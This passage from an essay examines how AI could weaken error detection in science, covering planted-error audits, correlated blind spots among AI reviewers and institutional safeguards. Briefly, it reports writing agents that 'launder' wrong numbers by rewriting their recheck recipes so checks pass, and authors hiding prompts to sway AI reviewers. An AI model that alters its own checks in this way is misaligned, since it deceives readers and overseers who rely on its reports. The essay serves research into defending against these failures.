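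In the other cases, nobody had to silence critics. Psychologists who tried one more analysis, editors who preferred striking results and neuroscientists who kept the default settings all did what seemed sensible. Such a failure is milder, because critics don't risk their lives, but harder to notice and end. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter against Lysenko two years after Stalin died, whereas no single death or resignation would have changed what the editors of psychology journals wanted to print.

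The cases also differ in how soon practice exposes a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where researchers can test hypotheses fairly easily, with psychology, where they often can't verify them with much confidence and errors last longer. A mathematician writing a formal proof learns about a bad step at once. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma may find out years later or never, and a developer whose safety assessment is wrong may find out only when a disaster happens.

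Fast feedback helps a field catch its mistakes only if somebody records it honestly. Soviet harvests tested Lysenko's methods every year, but he reported the results himself. AI companies have some of the same control over what outsiders learn, because they hold most of the records of how their models misbehave.

### How a field can tip

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a field could drift into shallow review without anyone wanting it to. In the model, authors either write for acceptance, choosing projects and wording that reviewers tend to reward, or do exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers either check a paper's important claims or rely on signs of quality that are easy to spot. People and AI systems can follow any of these practices.

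Let *x* be the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are shallow. Authors gradually switch to whichever practice pays them better, and so do reviewers:

rate of change of *x* = *x*(1 − *x*)(α + β*y*)

rate of change of *y* = ρ*y*(1 − *y*)(γ + κ*x*)

The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) make change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing. The sign of the last bracket in each line determines the direction of change. If α + β*y* is positive, writing for acceptance is better rewarded and *x* grows. If γ + κ*x* is positive, shallow review is better rewarded and *y* grows.

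The other letters describe the incentives:

- α is the advantage of writing for acceptance when every review is careful.
- β is how much that advantage grows as shallow review spreads.
- γ is the advantage of shallow review when no author writes for acceptance.
- κ is how much that advantage grows as more authors do, because they submit more papers or papers that take longer to check.
- ρ is how quickly reviewers adjust compared with authors.

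Setting each bracket to zero gives two thresholds, *y*\* = −α/β and *x*\* = −γ/κ. Suppose β and κ are positive and both thresholds lie between 0 and 1. If *x* and *y* both start below their thresholds, they shrink toward zero, and the field settles into exploratory research and careful review. If both start above, they grow toward 100%. Each outcome is stable because a few people who behave differently do worse than everyone else and switch back.

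In an invented field, getting a paper accepted is worth 1 unit to its author. Careful reviewers accept exploratory papers 30 percentage points more often than papers written for acceptance, while shallow reviewers accept papers written for acceptance 70 points more often than exploratory ones. Both kinds of paper take the same effort to produce. Then α is −0.3 and β is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. For reviewers, let γ be −0.4 and κ be 1. The thresholds are *y*\* = 30% for the share of shallow reviewers and *x*\* = 40% for the share of papers written for acceptance. A field that starts with both shares at 20% is below both thresholds, so it returns to careful review.

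Suppose AI makes papers written for acceptance take 0.2 units less effort to produce. This raises α to −0.1 and lowers *y*\* to 10%. With 20% of reviews shallow, authors now gain by writing for acceptance, so *x* rises. But *x* is still below 40%, so reviewers keep becoming more careful and *y* falls. The outcome depends on whether *y* drops below 10% before *x* reaches 40%.

| Production cost | ρ | What happens from *x* = *y* = 20% |
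|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Any | Both shares fall; careful review wins |
| Cheaper | 1 | *x* rises to 23%, then falls; careful review wins |
| Cheaper | 0.4 | *x* rises to 32%, then falls; careful review wins |
| Cheaper | 0.3 | *y* falls to 13%, then rises; shallow review wins |

To find where the outcome changes, divide one equation by the other and integrate. The border between the two outcomes runs through the point (*x*\*, *y*\*) and satisfies

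*G*(*y*) − *G*(*y*\*) = ρ[*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*\*)]

where *F*(*x*) = γ ln *x* − (γ + κ) ln(1 − *x*) and *G*(*y*) = α ln *y* − (α + β) ln(1 − *y*). At the starting point, the left side is 0.0367 and the square bracket is 0.1046. The start lies exactly on the border if ρ is 0.0367/0.1046, or about 0.35, and the field recovers only if reviewers adjust faster than that.

A single trend can mislead someone watching such a field. At ρ = 0.3, reviewing improves for a while before the field tips. At ρ = 1, the number of authors who write for acceptance rises for a while before the field recovers.

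Making papers easier to produce can also make a field more fragile without changing its behavior at first. If ρ is 1 and 20% of authors write for acceptance, the field initially recovers as long as fewer than about 53% of reviews are shallow. Once papers are easier to produce, that limit falls to about 29%, so a field where 40% of reviews are shallow would now tip, although it would have recovered before.

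Reversing the change in cost may not bring a tipped field back. If both shares have reached 90%, they are above the original thresholds too. If the cost of papers written for acceptance falls by more than 0.3 units, α turns positive and careful review alone can no longer keep authors doing exploratory research. Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they let authors who write for acceptance submit twice as many papers as other authors.

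Liu and colleagues measure scientific value separately because their equations alone don't make a tipped field worse for science. In their example, the field accepts 65% of submissions whether or not it tips. If an accepted paper written for acceptance is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one, tipping lowers the value per submission from 0.65 to 0.39, but anyone counting publications would see no change. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, tipping raises the value to 0.78.

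### How far to trust the model

Liu and colleagues did not fit the model to data. They call their numbers illustrative, and time in the model does not correspond to months or conference cycles. The model also leaves out that real authors mix both kinds of research, that reviewers can be careful about one section and skim another, and that people sometimes look ahead or agree to change together. The results also depend on whether the number of accepted papers is limited. In one variation with a limit, about a quarter of authors kept writing for acceptance even though nearly all review was careful.

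The result depends most on β and κ being positive. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, cosmetic rewriting raised AI reviewers' scores, which suggests that some shallow review rewards writing for acceptance. But the experiment did not compare different kinds of research, so it can't give a value for β. Measuring κ would require randomly assigning some reviewers more work and recording how much they check.

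AI could also lower κ. If it made important claims much quicker to verify, extra papers would put less pressure on reviewers. When Liu and colleagues set κ to zero and kept γ negative, both starting points they tested led to careful review, including one where 80% of authors wrote for acceptance and 80% of reviews were shallow.

Other models produce thresholds through different mechanisms. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives a condition under which a researcher gains nothing personally by working to get the right answer, because too few people check. In the model in *The Certainty Bound* (2026), false findings lead to more false findings because scientists choose new hypotheses by following up published results, and any hypothesis based on a false result is also false.

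Suppose a follow-up to a true result is itself true 30% of the time, 10% of the first hypotheses are true, and studies have 80% power. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, the share of true hypotheses rises over successive rounds and settles at about 25%. At 30.9%, the rate that Simmons and colleagues got by combining three flexible choices, the share falls from 10% to 6.7%, then 4.7%, and keeps falling. Researchers test worse ideas each round because they take them from the literature, even though their methods haven't become worse.

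These models show that gradual changes can have abrupt and lasting effects, but we need measurements to determine whether any real field is near a threshold.

### Signs that the checks are getting weaker

**A falling catch rate for planted errors** is the most direct warning sign, since the catch rate measures detection itself. This sign comes from the case of AI review at conferences. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the measurement is affordable. The team planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI reviewers for about $930 in AI fees. The errors ranged from a slightly altered decimal to percentages that added up to more than 100.

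The catch rate could fall for innocent reasons, such as a change of model or instructions. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions alone raised the catch rate of Claude Code, a coding agent, from 28.8% to 61.0%. The planted errors may also have become subtler, so organizers should keep the mix of errors constant and give the same papers to human reviewers.

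Organizers would also need to count false alarms. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a short list of the kinds of error to look for, the share of astrophysics errors it caught rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. But among the errors it reported in the unaltered papers, the share that were clearly false rose from 8.7% to 17.1%. Small changes are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of errors caught, organizers would need at least 1,500 planted errors in each round.

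**Growing overlap between checkers** was the hidden problem in brain imaging. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows why it matters. If two checkers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

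Suppose each checker misses 30% of errors and *r* is 0.2. Then 13.2% of errors get past both. If each checker improves and misses only 20%, but *r* rises to 0.6, 13.6% get past both, slightly more than before. This could happen with AI models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers.

In the planted-error test by Zubeldia and colleagues, correlations between six reviewers or groups of reviewers ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54. The two lowest-overlap results they highlight came from reviewers that used different methods. One had to retrieve and read the cited papers, and the other wrote programs to check numbers. Their catches of citation and numerical errors were nearly unrelated.

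Buying models from different companies may help less. In one of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, using models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that share rose slightly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different types of AI judge, language models and cheaper specialized models, tended to err in the same places.

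Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test for shared errors that needs no answer key. The test asks two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The test misses models that get both answers backward, since their answers look consistent. Overlap in what checkers miss may also grow without the checkers getting worse, because those that have eliminated the easy errors will miss the same hard ones.

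The colonoscopy and programming studies raise the worry that **fewer people can check work without AI**. *Automating the practice of science* describes a "paradox of automation": as an imperfect system takes over more of the work, people step in less often, but their contributions matter more. A field could test for this each year by asking a random sample of its members to find planted errors without AI. It should report how many people pass as well as the average score, because a few excellent checkers can hide a decline among everyone else. Worse results might be harmless if machines have made the skill unnecessary, or temporary if people are just out of practice.

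### Signs in the published record

**Failures disappearing from reports** would have been a warning sign in psychology long before the large replication projects. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) describes something similar in research funding. When Sobkowicz asked funding agencies how many of their projects had failed, they said either that none had or that they did not provide such information. One senior official suggested that the honest answer was "we do not know".

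This is one physicist's experience, but others could repeat the exercise by comparing the studies a laboratory or research agent reported with all the ones it started. A high success rate could also mean that researchers are choosing safe questions, which may be bad for discovery but doesn't make their results wrong.

**Fewer corrections per paper** can mean that nobody is looking for mistakes, or that journals are unwilling to publish evidence of them, as Ritchie and colleagues found when they tried to publish a failed replication. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that authors have a reason to hide their mistakes, because journals offer them little between a brief notice that later readers may miss and a full retraction. Programmers, by contrast, release fixes all the time without shocking anyone.

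Corrections arrive late, so dividing this year's corrections by this year's papers understates the correction rate in a growing field. Suppose 1% of papers are always corrected three years after publication, while the number of papers doubles every three years. This year's corrections will equal only 0.5% of this year's papers, even though the share of papers that get corrected hasn't changed. A better measure is the share of each year's papers corrected within a fixed time after publication. Even then, a fall may mean that authors are fixing more errors before publication, as some mathematicians now do with AI.

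**Refuted findings coming back** would show that a field is detecting errors but losing track of them. Psychologists widely believed in ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, until a large multi-lab replication found little support for it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that an AI system that retrieves only the older, positive studies could propose ego depletion as a promising research topic. The mistake would come from the literature the system had read, not from the system inventing anything.

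Researchers could test for this by asking AI tools for project ideas in areas where a famous finding has failed to replicate, and counting how often the tools suggest building on that finding without mentioning the failure. Returning to such a finding is sometimes reasonable, because a replication can be wrong or someone may have a better version of the idea.

**Conclusions that outsiders can't recheck** are a problem for autonomous research systems, as the audit by Luo and colleagues showed, and for safety assessments that rely on redacted evidence. Outsiders could track this by taking a random sample of important claims each year and recording how many they can verify from public material. Some secrecy is justified, for example to protect patients' privacy or avoid helping attackers. But it still prevents outsiders from finding errors, so a field should report how much of its evidence is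 secret, whatever the reason.

### A rising cost of dissent

Soviet genetics is the clearest example of people losing their jobs for being right. Counting public objections doesn't reveal this danger, because critics go quiet both when they are afraid and when they have been persuaded. A better measure is the gap between what people say anonymously and what they say under their own names. Every year, a field could ask its members to predict which findings would replicate, as the SCORE project did, and compare their answers with the published criticism.

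It could also track what happens to people and organizations after they criticize something important. For AI companies, this would include whether outside evaluators lose access after an unfavorable report. There would be few cases, and each would need a closer look, since an evaluator might lose access because of a security breach, or a scientist might lose a grant because her criticism was careless. The gap between private and public opinion can also have an innocent explanation, since people often have doubts they don't consider solid enough to publish.

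### Reading the signs together

Ecologists have looked for general signs that a lake or forest is about to change abruptly. Near a tipping point, such systems may recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more. Sobkowicz would like to find similar signals for science, but he cautions that the ecological ones have high false-alarm rates and often fail on real data. He also estimates that citation manipulation shows up quickly, while a decline in research integrity takes a long time to appear in retractions and failed replications.

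A field that watches all eight signs will have frequent false alarms. If each sign has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year and they are independent, there will be at least one false alarm in 57% of years. If the field waited until three signs went off in the same year, it would respond to false alarms in only about 4% of years, but it would also react later to real problems.

However, rapid growth alone can produce several of these signs at once. A field that grows quickly will have busier reviewers, more inexperienced members and, on a simple count, fewer corrections per paper, even if its checks work as well as ever. People may also start working toward a measure once their careers depend on it. If conferences rewarded reviewers for catching planted errors, reviewers would learn what planted errors look like, and the catch rate could rise while real errors went unnoticed.

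## Safeguards and how to test them

People have proposed many ways to protect error detection, but researchers have tried only some of them on real papers. Planting known errors is especially useful because it can test the other safeguards too. An organizer can add a new kind of checker, plant more errors, and see whether the catch rate rises.

### Planting errors

Suppose a conference plants 60 errors in a set of papers and its reviewers find 42. (These numbers, and those in the capture–recapture example below, are illustrative.) The catch rate is 70%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 80%. Halving its width would take about 240 planted errors.

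The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If the reviewers found 21 real errors in the same papers, and real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the papers contain about 21/0.7 = 30 real errors, so the reviewers missed about nine. Across the whole interval for the catch rate, the estimate of missed errors ranges from 5 to 16.

That estimate depends on which kinds of errors the conference plants. Suppose 48 of the 60 errors were insertions, such as an altered number, and 12 were omissions, such as a deleted statement about excluded participants. The reviewers found 40 of the insertions (83%) but only 2 of the omissions (17%). A conference that planted only insertions would report a catch rate of 83%. If half of the real errors are omissions, the true rate is 50%.

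Catch rates in published tests vary at least this much. Litvak's best system caught 71% of his planted errors. The best system in *ProReviewer* (2026), which ran on a small model, caught 27% of errors planted in papers' findings, results or conclusions. People don't necessarily do better. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study of reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* that used three papers, each containing nine planted major errors. More than 400 reviewers read each paper, and on average they spotted 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors. If three reviewers each found a third of the errors independently, together they would find about 70%.

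Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper, three with a few planted errors and one without any. They used the unaltered copy to count false alarms, and spread the errors over three copies to keep each copy realistic. They chose papers posted after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the original. The AI fees were $27 to $35 per paper, including planting the errors and judging the reviews.

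Litvak has published his errors, so he says they can no longer be used as a test, but he thinks anyone could repeat the exercise with ten new papers.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Software engineers have used this method, called capture–recapture, since 1992 to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. Each inspector's list of defects counts as one catch.

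Suppose one checker finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they have found 50. The first checker found 20 of the second checker's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of all the errors, then her 40 are two-thirds of 60. In general, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of errors on both. So the checkers have apparently missed 10 errors.

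This works only if the checks are independent. Suppose the papers contain another 30 errors that neither checker can detect, perhaps because both run on the same model. The two lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 60. But there would be 90 errors, and the checkers would have missed 40 of them.

A partial blind spot also makes the estimate too low. If there are 100 errors and two independent checkers each find 50, about 25 will be on both lists and the estimate will be right. If their catches have a correlation of 0.2, about 30 will be on both lists and the estimate falls to 83. Together the checkers have found 70 errors, so the estimate implies that they missed 13, when they actually missed 30. In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, 0.2 was at the low end of the correlations between reviewers.

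Planting errors of many kinds helps because the organizer can see which ones the checkers missed. If both checkers miss nearly every planted omission, the organizer can tell that the estimate of 60 leaves out most of the real omissions too.

False alarms raise the estimate instead. If the first checker also listed 10 things that weren't errors, the estimate would rise to 50 × 30 / 20 = 75. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They estimated how often its files used definitions from other files and compared each estimate with the true number. A text search whose matches were 82% correct produced an estimate 22% too high, as the formula predicts.

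*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, the estimates were inaccurate and often much too low. The paper recommends a version called the jackknife, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others. With two checkers, its simplest form takes the number of different errors found and adds half the number that only one checker found, which gives 50 + 30/2 = 65 in the example. No version can count errors that every checker is certain to miss.

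### Different models and different methods

An organizer who discovers a shared blind spot might add models from other companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this helps. He asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. If *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, *k* judges are worth

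*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes on this measure. They also took a small panel of the most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that ranked 15th or lower on their own. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly raised its accuracy. Organizers should therefore judge a new checker by what it adds to the panel. Both studies used short questions on which people themselves disagree, so the numbers may not carry over to finding errors in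 papers.

Changing how an AI reviewer checks a paper can improve error detection more than changing the model. Zubeldia and colleagues built an AI reviewer called Skepthical that has to download and read the papers a manuscript cites. It caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the other models had already learned much of the literature. Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did, so an organizer who wants a checker to use a particular method has to require it.

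Such checkers cost more. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper in AI fees, compared with about 50 cents for a single model. Refine.ink, a commercial tool in Litvak's test, cost $8.77 for each error it caught, compared with about four cents for the leading models. But it caught more errors that the best model had missed than any other system did. Human reviewers also add criticisms that AI reviewers don't make. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the two groups mostly criticized different paragraphs of the same papers.

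### Records that an agent cannot rewrite

Journals could require authors to release their code and the logs of any AI agents they used. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, access to these records raised an AI auditor's accuracy from 54% to 82%. The requirement would add work, including preparing and storing the records and removing private data or trade secrets.

Records help less if an agent can edit them. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tests writing agents on drafts in which each important number comes with a recipe for recalculating it. The researchers planted wrong numbers and had agents revise the drafts. They call a planted number "laundered" if the agent kept it and changed the recipe so that the check passed. A reader who reran the recipe would then find nothing wrong. To prevent this, a laboratory could store the original logs somewhere the agent can't change them.

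Readers also need to find the relevant record among thousands of files. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions. Readers could then check one link at a time. So far Ma has built only a prototype. Authors might leave out the assumptions they haven't noticed, which are often the ones most worth checking.

### Random deep audits

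Tax authorities audit a few returns and rely on the threat of an audit to keep other people honest. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated the same approach in science in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*. They added auditors to Smaldino and McElreath's model, in which careless laboratories publish more and gradually displace careful ones. The auditors periodically examined one established laboratory's whole record and closed the laboratory if its false-positive rate was in the worst third.

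| Share of papers audited | Simulations that avoided collapse |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| 1.35% | 71% |
| 1.94% | 95% |

At the highest rate, audits would add about $169 to the cost of each published paper, or $15.9 million a year for research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

Most of the benefit came from Barnett and colleagues' assumption that, after each audit, the audited laboratory, the one it came from and any it had founded would all become more careful. Real laboratories might just improve their paperwork. In the model, auditors could also see a laboratory's true false-positive rate, though adding random errors of up to about 20% made little difference. Barnett and colleagues say that only a real trial can settle whether audits work.

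AI could also make deep audits much more expensive. If one auditor needs a month for every ten papers, the 100 papers that the research system FARS completed in nine and a half days would keep ten auditors busy for a month.

### Paying people to check, and keeping some of them unaided

Specialists can find problems that general reviewers miss. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) describes a randomized trial in which a journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers of some manuscripts, and those manuscripts improved. Training existing reviewers seems less promising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of 22 randomized trials, found that training had no measurable effect on the quality of reviews.

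Neither result shows that pay or career credit would make reviewers find more errors, though either incentive might persuade scarce specialists to take part. The 42 hours needed to judge 364 AI comments on one paper would cost about $2,100 at the salary Barnett and colleagues assumed for auditors, about $50 an hour. Paying for each error reported would encourage trivial complaints, so an editor would have to confirm that an error matters before paying for it.

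A field could also reserve a random sample of papers for people to check without AI. Reviewers would stay in practice, and their findings would show what AI reviewers miss. However, it is hard to ensure that people work unaided. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers who had to work without AI admitted to using it. If every reviewer had the same chance of breaking the rule, only 0.775³, or about 47%, of papers with three reviewers would get no AI-assisted review. A conference could instead have a few reviewers work in a supervised room, which would cost more but produce results that people could trust.

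### Replication and protection for critics

Large projects in psychology showed how much replication can reveal, but replicating every claim would take too long. Funders could replicate a random sample of claims to estimate how reliable a field is. They could also replicate claims that other people are about to rely on. If 25 of 50 randomly chosen claims replicated, the 95% confidence interval would run from 37% to 63%. That would show that the field had a serious problem, but a sample of this size could not detect a small change from one year to the next.

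None of this helps if critics can't safely report what they find. Journals could promise to consider failed replications of papers they have published, which would have helped Ritchie and colleagues. AI companies could give outside evaluators contracts that don't let the company veto what they report, as Anthropic has done with METR. Editors who make this promise will have to spend time on some poor criticism, and neither measure can stop quieter punishment, such as leaving a critic out of the next collaboration. The evidence for protecting critics is mainly historical, with Soviet genetics as the extreme case.

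### Who should run the tests, and what should follow

The developers of a checker shouldn't be the only people who test it. Zubeldia and colleagues finalized Skepthical before choosing the astrophysics papers, which kept them from tuning it to those papers. But half of the criticisms from all the reviewers were mathematical, and the team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which of these were false alarms. If that module has a blind spot, the test could overestimate Skepthical's performance.

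A funder or scientific society could pay an independent group to plant errors in copies of papers, keep the errors secret, and publish the results afterward. Authors would have to agree to this use of their papers, and editors would need a list of the altered copies so that none got published by accident.

Organizers should decide before the test what each result will lead them to do. Suppose a conference wants its reviewers to catch at least 60% of errors and plants 60:

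| Errors found | What the 95% interval shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 44 or more | The whole interval is above 60% | Continue |
| 29 to 43 | The interval includes 60% | Plant more errors before deciding |
| 28 or fewer | The whole interval is below 60% | Act |

The result of 42 falls in the middle row, so even a 70% catch rate would not be enough for the conference to rely on its reviewers. The conference should also apply the rule to each kind of error. The reviewers found only 2 of the 12 omissions (an interval of about 5% to 45%), so the conference should act on omissions now, for example by requiring authors to complete a disclosure checklist.

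When the overall rate is too low, a conference could slow publication by accepting fewer submissions or giving reviewers more time. If only the failing checker had reviewed a study, an AI developer could temporarily stop counting it in its safety assessment without anyone having to retract it.

Triggers can also loosen the rules. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) want institutions to decide now how they will respond if AI review proves as reliable as expert review. Otherwise, institutions may still be writing rules for today's models after those models have been replaced.

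### What journals, conferences and funders do now

Conferences have different rules on using AI in reviewing. Baumann and colleagues compared the rules of several AI conferences and found that ICLR let reviewers use AI to write reviews in 2026, while NeurIPS prohibited this in 2025. ICML's *LLM Policy* allows the organizers to reject the papers of reviewers who break its rules, and the organizers did so in 2026. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) announces a trial of several AI tools at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, where people remain responsible for the reviews.

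Other organizations focus on authorship. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) says that PREreview, a site for public reviews of unpublished papers, expects people to write every review. The site has found reviews that seem to come from undisclosed AI, and people who disclose their AI use but publish many reviews very quickly. NeurIPS (2026) requires people to write a substantial part of any position paper, and planned to ask for evidence of human involvement in 123 submissions, or 12.7% of the total. New South Korean guidelines restrict AI use and ban hidden prompts, which some authors use to influence AI reviewers, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

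A few programs come closer to the safeguards discussed here. Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society are adding Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* set out rewards and penalties for reviewers in language research. In NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, the organizers record every exchange between participating reviewers and the language model. Science Foundation Ireland, a research funder, had introduced random audits of laboratory scientists by 2018. At AI laboratories, the closest equivalent is the outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

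Most of these rules govern who or what may write a paper or a review. A conference could enforce them perfectly and still not know what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### Would safeguards slow useful work?

Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of AI agents a research area and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents produced more than the researchers could review in several months. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. If most such work is sound, holding all of it back for review could do more harm than the mistakes would.

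People can publish a result without relying on it. Gusev and Bernal Neira released the agents' output unedited and said that they had not checked all of it. A medical or safety decision based on that output can wait for an independent check while other researchers continue to explore it. Planted-error audits need only a sample of papers, so they delay very little. Deep audits and replications take months, so they make most sense when a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse.

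A more serious objection is that people start working toward whatever an organization measures. Briand and colleagues warn that if inspectors have to find a minimum number of defects, they may stop when they reach it. Organizers who plant errors can make such gaming harder by writing new errors each time, varying the kinds, and comparing the results with real errors found later. They can also use the catch rate to judge the system as a whole and reward reviewers only for finding real errors. These steps don't remove the problem completely, especially when a company can train a model on past tests.

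### Ranking the safeguards by evidence

| Rank | Safeguard | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Funded replication | Large projects retested hundreds of published claims, and many failed | In use |
| 2 | Planted-error audits | Several experiments measured catch rates, but not whether regular audits improve a field | Mostly in research studies |
| 3 | Release of code and workflow records | A controlled test with an AI auditor, and the brain-imaging case | In use, but patchy |
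| 4 | Checkers with different models and methods | Different methods helped in astrophysics but not clearly in machine learning; different models helped less | Early use |
| 5 | Paid and credited checking | A randomized trial supports adding statisticians, but it did not test pay or credit | In limited use |
| 6 | A reserved share of unaided checking | Indirect evidence about lost skill and AI blind spots | Proposal |
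| 7 | Random deep audits | A simulation | Proposal, though one funder has introduced a form of them |
| 8 | Protection for critics | Historical cases | Mostly a proposal |

Formal proof and Registered Reports have strong support as well, but each suits only particular kinds of research.

The ranking reflects how well people have tested each safeguard, not how much it matters. Protection for critics comes last partly because researchers can't randomly assign people to be persecuted. But the other seven safeguards all depend on it, because someone has to be free to publish a low catch rate or a failed replication.
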